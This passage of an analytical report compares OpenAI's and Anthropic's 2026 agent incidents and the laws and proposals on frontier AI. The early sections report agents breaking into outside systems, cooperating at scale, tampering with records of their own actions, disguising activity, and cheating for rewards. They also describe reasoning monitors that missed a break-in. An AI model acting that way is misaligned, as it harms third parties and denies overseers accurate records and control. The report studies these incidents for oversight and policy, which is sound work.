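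AISI responded the fastest. It stopped all the runs within an hour of the first alert and published its account a week later, after telling GitHub, which hosted the attacked project. It was watching one exercise, whereas OpenAI had to search through billions of runs. AISI also admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. It has no product to protect, which probably made it easier to be candid.

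OpenAI's and Anthropic's first accounts were too mild. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* noted that each company later reported more than it had at first. Anthropic's initial comment on the UK test, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), was mostly about how to evaluate agents safely. By October, Anthropic was calling Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

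Anthropic corrected its account after its own further research, while OpenAI admitted the wiki episode only after outsiders had published it. This is the clearest difference between the two companies in the record, but it rests on very few cases. By 30 July, Anthropic had also seen how the public reacted to a rival's incident, which gave it a strong reason to publish its own news before outsiders did.

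Both companies tightened controls on internet access, extended monitoring, brought in METR and promised regular reports on misaligned behaviour. This is weak evidence of a race to the top, because each was also reacting to its own failures.

### Why incident counts cannot rank companies

OpenAI has published 19 cases and Anthropic four break-ins, but this does not show that OpenAI's models fail more often. The number of cases a company reports depends on four things:

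reported cases = agent runs × failure rate × share found × share published

Take two imaginary developers. A has safer models, searches thoroughly and publishes everything it finds.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent runs | 2 million | 3 million |
| Serious failures per million runs | 10 | 20 |
| Serious failures | 20 | 60 |
| Share found | 80% | 25% |
| Share of those published | 100% | One third |
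| Reported cases | 16 | 5 |

A has a third as many failures as B but reports three times as many. Adjusting for use does not correct this, since A still reports 8 cases per million runs and B fewer than 2. If B searched for failures as well as A does and published everything it found, its count would rise from 5 to 48 with no additional failures. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI, where many of the published cases were found in searches made months after the event.

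The two companies also count different things. All four of Anthropic's incidents were break-ins to outside systems, while OpenAI's list includes concealed mistakes and fabricated data. Anthropic grouped seven runs into four incidents. AISI counted 19 separate actions in ten runs, and the attack on Hugging Face, with 700 agents, usually counts as one incident. The choice of unit, such as incidents, runs or actions, could make either company look worse.

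Short lists of incidents at other developers are not reassuring either. According to The Decoder, METR documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically and have independent researchers study the worst. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are not known to publish lists like OpenAI's.

Even a complete list of incidents would not explain much by itself. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public incident reports usually leave out sensitive records, such as an agent's reasoning, that investigators need to find the cause. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed more than usual. OpenAI gave outsiders the agents' unedited reasoning, and Anthropic published the whole transcript of the worst Mythos 5 incident.

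### What tests and incidents support together

There is no good evidence that Anthropic's strategy has produced better-behaved models than OpenAI's. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did worse than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the only 2026 test that used the same procedure for both, and the 2025 results were mixed. But at Hugging Face, hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated for days, and some tampered with the records of their own actions.

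Anthropic stressed that in its four incidents Claude worked alone and never tried to hide what it had done. But in the UK test, Mythos 5 offered to collaborate with other agents and disguised its earlier activity, so cooperation and concealment are not limited to OpenAI's models. Claude may have had less opportunity in Anthropic's incidents, because the agents in each one were running on their own.

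The failures have similar causes. In most of them, a persistent agent without its usual filters had a very hard or impossible task and an internet connection that nobody was monitoring closely. Both companies have also had trouble with models that learn in training to cheat for rewards. Avoiding this would require changes to training, and so far the two companies seem to be making much the same ones. Anthropic has some evidence that adding alignment exercises to training reduces the biased reasoning it saw in Mythos 5, but it found no single cause for that reasoning.

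Both companies also have weaknesses in monitoring. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because the model's reasoning described a simulation and the monitors also treated the situation as one. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI found that the written reasoning of its newer model Astra reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. If this continues, both companies will find fewer of their failures, and their incident counts could fall while their models get worse.

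Anthropic has a somewhat better record on disclosure. It volunteered its incidents, gave METR wider access and publicly withdrew an explanation that had suited it. OpenAI has since published more cases, in more detail, than any other developer, but it began after outsiders exposed one it had withheld. Its next serious incident will be a better test of the new rules, particularly of whether someone senior tells the affected party within days.

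## Industry-wide rules, voluntary and binding

As of early December 2026, the United States had no federal law setting safety standards for frontier models. Members of Congress had proposed several bills on frontier AI, but Congress had passed none. American developers were working under a voluntary accord, a few state laws and the general law that applies to any company, plus the European Union's AI Act for models they offered in Europe.

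### Why one company's promise is not enough

Each developer writes its own safety policy and can rewrite it, and the policy doesn't bind other companies. In February, Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause. OpenAI's policy lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model with weaker ones.

This matters because the least careful developer may account for most of the risk. Suppose four careful developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, a fifth has a 10% chance, and the risks are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is:

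1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.90 ≈ 13.5%

Total risk falls only to 11.8% if the four careful developers halve their own risk, but to 4.9% if the fifth instead cuts its risk to 1%. These numbers are invented, and the argument is weaker if danger depends mainly on capability, because then the most capable developers matter most. The worst known incidents of 2026 involved OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, though those two companies also disclose the most.

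In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, California senator Schiff (2026) applies this reasoning to independent monitors inside AI companies. He welcomes the idea but wants a law that requires them at every company. He cites social media as an industry that Congress left to regulate itself, with bad results.

### What uniform rules could get wrong

There is a good case against regulating too early. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why Anthropic asked only for transparency laws at first. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily.

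California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, already shows how a rule can become outdated. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and requires developers to publish a report with each new one. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer operations, so the requirement would not cover them, though Anthropic publishes such reports anyway. The law requires a state department to recommend updated definitions every year, but they would take effect only if the legislature adopted them.

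Differences between companies also let outsiders compare practices. Anthropic gave six METR employees broad access, while OpenAI asked four organisations to examine narrower questions. Nobody yet knows which arrangement finds more problems, and a law that prescribed one of them in detail would end the comparison early.

Rules can also favour large firms, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If audits and reports cost $20 million a year, they would take 4% of revenue at a company with annual revenue of $500 million, but 0.03% at Anthropic, based on its third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting smaller companies. The original FRONTIER Act, a July bill, set duties in tiers by the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

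These objections apply mostly to detailed rules that are hard to change, and much less to a duty to report incidents or a law that lets a regulator update technical standards. Amodei himself now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules.

### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, using the term that President Trump prefers for AI. The signatories were Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

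- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives all these reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

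The accord sets no penalty for breaking it. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and the text says Congress or regulators may eventually turn the measures into law. According to Basu, Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility.

Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, noted that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices. She added that such controls can fail, as when the model behind the Hugging Face attack got around OpenAI's isolation measures. The accord is therefore likely to change more at companies with few outside checks, such as xAI, than at Anthropic or OpenAI.

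*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has since set 31 December as the deadline for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor, but unless someone also sets standards for auditors, a company can meet the deadline by hiring a lenient one.

### State and European laws

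California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of its requirements apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new frontier model, and send state officials summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law also protects whistleblowers. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

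SB 53 partly solves the problem of promises that companies can rewrite. It makes it illegal for a developer to break a promise in its published framework while that promise stands, but the developer can still change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would therefore not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause.

New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027 and imposes similar duties. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An earlier version would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state dropped that ban when it brought the law closer to California's. Illinois passed its own frontier AI law, SB 315, in 2026.

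Developers must report serious incidents within 15 days in California, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and within 72 hours in New York. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia that an agent had broken into its Medicare portal, but California's deadline probably would not have applied, because an agent can steal files from a foreign government without meeting the law's definition of a critical incident. Most of the law's categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this materially raises catastrophic risk.

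The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models offered in Europe, wherever the developer is based. Developers must document their models and have a copyright policy. Developers of the most capable models must also test for and reduce large-scale risks, secure the model and report serious incidents without undue delay. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is in this group. All these duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order its withdrawal from the market, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

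The penalties differ enormously. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, the largest European fine would be:

0.03 × $68 billion ≈ $2 billion

California's maximum penalty for one violation equals about eight minutes of the same revenue. That amount alone would not deter a company from breaking the law, but a penalty could still matter as a public finding that the company broke its word.

A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply with the European act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but it must still obey the act. The act's main weakness for frontier risk is that its duties apply to models on the market, so most of them may not apply to a model that a company uses only for its own research.

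State lawmakers are still adding proposals. On 7 December, California legislators introduced bills for stronger human oversight, safety standards, emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

### The proposals in Congress

Congress spent much of 2026 arguing over preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have blocked state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The original FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July. Its sponsors took its provisions on audits and transparency reports from the broader Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

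Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. It too would have overridden state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

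By December, none of the three leading proposals would override stronger state laws, a shift that Hashim and colleagues call remarkable. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
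| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What a model must satisfy | No binding federal safety standard | Government approval before release | Government safety standards |
| Main sanction | Government can block a dangerous model | No release without approval | Blocked releases, emergency orders, civil penalties and liability to third parties |
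| Limit on pace | None directly | None directly | Regulator can limit the growth of capabilities |

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the act as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

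The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that deals directly with the pace of development. Under it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, could limit how fast capabilities grow or what goes into building models, and could require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

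The act's main weakness is timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start after 18 months. If Congress passed the act in March 2027, those measures would start in September 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks full recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027.

Two narrower proposals would add to these. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). Another House draft would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

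Every bill that has not passed will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both houses, but a bill will still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### Which differences the rules would narrow

The table sets the main differences between developers against these laws and proposals.

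| Difference | Accord and existing laws | Proposals that would go further |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halting rules | SB 53 and RAISE hold a company to its own policy; the EU can order a model off the market | All three bills let the government block a model; SAFE AI adds common standards |
| Evaluator access | The accord calls for an outside auditor; the EU can evaluate models itself | SAFE AI puts government evaluators inside companies; FRONTIER and MONITOR use independent organisations |
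| Incident disclosure | SB 53, RAISE and the EU act require reports of sufficiently serious incidents | SAFE AI requires incident reporting nationally |
| Pace | No limit | SAFE AI allows limits; the California bills include a temporary moratorium |
| Ownership | The accord calls for an independent board committee | None changes who controls a developer |

These rules would affect differences in ownership least. Zuckerberg would still have about 60% of the votes at Meta, and Anthropic's founders would keep their special share. A board committee can report a problem to directors, but if a founder can replace those directors, acting on its advice depends on his goodwill. The founder's control would matter less if an outside regulator could block a model, because he could not overrule the regulator.

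### Would any rule have required Anthropic's six-week delay?

None of the rules in force in November 2026 would have required Anthropic to postpone its training run. The accord sets no limit on speed. SB 53 would have required a delay only if Anthropic's own policy did, and that policy commits the company to one only in two unlikely situations. The EU act does not require developers to get permission before they start training.

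The FRONTIER and MONITOR proposals would probably not have helped either. MONITOR requires approval before release, and Anthropic had not started training the model. FRONTIER's power to block applies to dangerous models, and there was no model to test.

The SAFE AI Act could have required the delay, because it would let CAISI limit the inputs to a new model or the growth in its capabilities. But CAISI would first have had to write such a limit, and most of the act would take effect only after 18 months, so Congress would have had to pass it by May 2025. The emergency power would have been available sooner, but it would have been a poor fit, because Jacobs describes it as a way to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

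Amodei's own proposals for legislation come closer. He wants companies to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model, and wants the government to be able to block training that poses an unacceptable risk. His proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would not have applied directly, because it restricts using a finished model to improve later ones, not starting a training run.

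No existing law would have required OpenAI to match the delay, since one company's voluntary decision does not bind its rivals. Under the SAFE AI Act, a limit on all frontier developers would bind OpenAI whatever Anthropic did. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that OpenAI disclosed, on the same day as Amodei's essay, that it had paused training its most capable models in September. So both companies had interrupted training that autumn, but each did so separately and for its own reasons.

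### When rivals agree to slow down

Anthropic and OpenAI could in principle agree to delay releasing new products, but this might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Under a joint delay, customers get fewer choices and may pay more. A court could see the agreement as a cartel-like limit on output.

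Good intentions are a weak defence for agreements that limit competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a rule among American engineers not to bid against each other on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and an industry could not exempt itself.

The penalties can include criminal fines of $100 million or more for companies and up to ten years in prison for individuals. Injured customers can also recover three times their losses. If a joint delay let developers charge customers an extra $1 billion, they would owe $3 billion in damages, plus any fine. Prosecutors might well decline to bring a criminal case over an open safety agreement, but they cannot stop customers from suing.

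Several kinds of coordination carry much less legal risk. A company can decide on its own to slow down, as Anthropic did, and a rival can independently do the same, because similar behaviour alone does not prove an agreement. Companies can lobby together for a law, and they can agree on how to test models, which is ordinary standard-setting. The regular meetings under the White House accord would become riskier if participants moved from discussing test methods to discussing release dates or the common limits on pretraining loss that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed.

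Congress would have to create any antitrust exemption. The exemption could allow named developers to agree on limits to training, internal use or release, for safety reasons only and under a government agency's supervision. To protect customers, the terms should be public and expire after a fixed time, and the companies should still be banned from discussing prices, customers or wages. The Defense Production Act is a partial model. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used it for medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. The Act is usually used to increase supply, so using it to slow an industry would invite a challenge.

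A binding limit from a regulator would avoid most of this, because each company would be obeying the law and would not need an agreement with its rivals. It would also be harder to leave than a voluntary agreement, which a company could withdraw from as soon as it thought it could win.

Either way, someone would have to check compliance. Developers would need to show what they were training and how much compute they used, but giving this information directly to competitors would create a new antitrust problem and reveal trade secrets. An independent body could collect the records and publish only whether each company kept to the limit. Without checks, companies would be tempted to cheat, as in Fudenberg and Koh's race model.

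Chinese developers make any American limit less effective. The EU act applies to them if they offer a model in Europe, but neither American nor European regulators can easily inspect a training run in China. Users can also download a model with open weights even if its developer has no office or customers in their country. A limit on American developers would therefore slow the leading companies but have little effect on those behind them.

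Amodei's answer combines export controls with diplomacy. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei supports three bills on the chip trade, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Amodei also welcomed American steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would help both governments respond to a runaway agent, but it would not limit what either country builds.

### Existing law as a lever

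Prosecutors and regulators are already acting without new AI laws. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face. The state argues that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). If a court agreed, developers would have a strong reason to control their internal agents, including those they never sell. But the case could take years, and a settlement might leave the legal question open.

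The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. It confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed both companies, and CBS News reported that the agency was seeking records of safety incidents and safeguards. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could be expensive and might force changes to its models.

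The FTC is using its ordinary power over unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company advertises a safeguard that it does not use, it may be deceiving its customers. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order that lasts for many years and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Enforcement makes published safety promises more credible, but it also gives lawyers a reason to make them vaguer, so it works best alongside a law that requires certain promises.

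Investors can also sue, although such suits protect them rather than the public. They can sue over Anthropic's prospectus. Rules against securities fraud also apply to private share sales, so delaying its listing does not exempt OpenAI.

The SAFE AI Act would extend developers' liability to their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would still not fully deter them from risking a catastrophe that would cost more than they could pay. Amodei wants new safety rules to add to existing liability, not replace it.

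### What Anthropic asks of lawmakers

Anthropic's position changed twice in 2026. In June, Amodei proposed rules modelled on aviation, under which models above a compute threshold would have to pass outside tests and the government could block those that failed. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) explained in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill was much weaker than the June proposals. The proposals of 30 November went further than those of June.

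| Anthropic's proposal | Who would check models | Who could stop a model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June essay | A government agency, or private bodies that it authorises | The government could block release |
| October draft bill | Evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asked it to |
| November essay | Government agencies or licensed third parties, plus embedded evaluators | The government could block release, internal use or training |

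Under the October draft, the court would have owed no deference to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. It would also have had to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not mention the harm from leaving the model available. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected that without common standards, auditors would compete by offering the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits.

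The draft would also have overridden three state laws, SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315, which Amodei said in June that Anthropic had helped to pass. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. But Hashim thought the draft's provisions on security, escaped models and automated AI research were better than those in the original FRONTIER Act.

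Amodei's November essay sets out five principles:

- Companies should assess risks when they start to train a frontier model or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside testers they license, should test and audit frontier models.
- Every frontier company should give embedded evaluators access close to an employee's.
- A waiting period of 60 to 90 days should pass before a significantly more capable model can help improve later ones. A qualified agency could make it much longer.
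- An agency should pace the frontier by stopping models that reach a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

Parekh points out that having the power to stop training is close to requiring a licence to train. Amodei also now wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, the opposite of the October draft's approach.

Lifland supports the first three principles and the power to block a model, though he expects bitter disputes over how to judge the risk. He and Amodei differ over how to limit the pace. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on the compute used for capability research, because thresholds reward a company for making its models safer. Lifland prefers the cap, partly because researchers cannot yet judge reliably whether a model is safe enough.

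The approaches also have different commercial effects. Anthropic has large compute commitments, so a cap could leave it paying for chips it could not use for capability research. Its preference for thresholds therefore fits its financial interests as well as its stated reasoning.

### What OpenAI asks of lawmakers

Altman and Brockman set out OpenAI's position in *People must remain in control of the future*, published a few hours after Amodei's essay. They want shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which developers would raise only as they prove their safeguards. According to Parekh, their essay includes no role for government, no waiting period and no means of enforcement. A company could therefore endorse it without accepting any new legal duty, and the antitrust problem would remain.

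OpenAI's earlier positions also varied. In 2023 Altman told the Senate that a government agency should license the most powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for federal protection from state AI laws. That August it asked California to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

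The companies also differed over SB 1047, a stricter California bill that would have required safety plans and the ability to shut a model down. In 2024, Anthropic asked lawmakers to remove penalties that applied before any harm had occurred. After they amended the bill, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. Anthropic later endorsed SB 53 before it passed, while OpenAI did not. Anthropic has therefore supported more regulation than OpenAI, but it has worked to soften the bills it supported.

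### Lobbying, election money and regulatory capture

OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while Meta spent about $26 million. These totals don't show which policies each company lobbied for.

Election spending is a clearer sign of direction. In 2025, Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes many state AI rules and attacked Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. The money was their own, not OpenAI's, but Brockman is the company's president and signed both the White House accord and the November essay. In February 2026, Anthropic itself gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. That is a small sum for a company with Anthropic's revenue.

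Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, either by demanding rules that keep smaller competitors out or by replacing strong rules with weak ones. Critics usually accuse Anthropic of the first, and there is some basis for this. Chip export controls slow Chinese developers, whose cheap models compete with Claude, and the cost of an audit matters much less to Anthropic than to a new company. But the main proposals focus on frontier developers, so Anthropic would face all of the costs, while most start-ups would face few of them.

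Anthropic's October draft is better evidence of an attempt to weaken the rules. It would have removed state laws, let evaluators certify themselves and made dangerous models harder to block. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks Anthropic feared that the government would use strong powers against it in particular. That fear was reasonable after its dispute with the Pentagon. Fair procedures and a right of appeal would address that fear without weakening the rules for everyone.

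OpenAI's essay proposes no law, so it carries little risk of regulatory capture but also would not restrain a careless company. Amodei's November principles would restrain Anthropic more than any existing American law does. But they are still an outline, while the October draft was a bill that Anthropic was showing to lawmakers. When Congress takes up the SAFE AI and MONITOR proposals in 2027, the changes each company requests will be better evidence of what it wants than its essays are.
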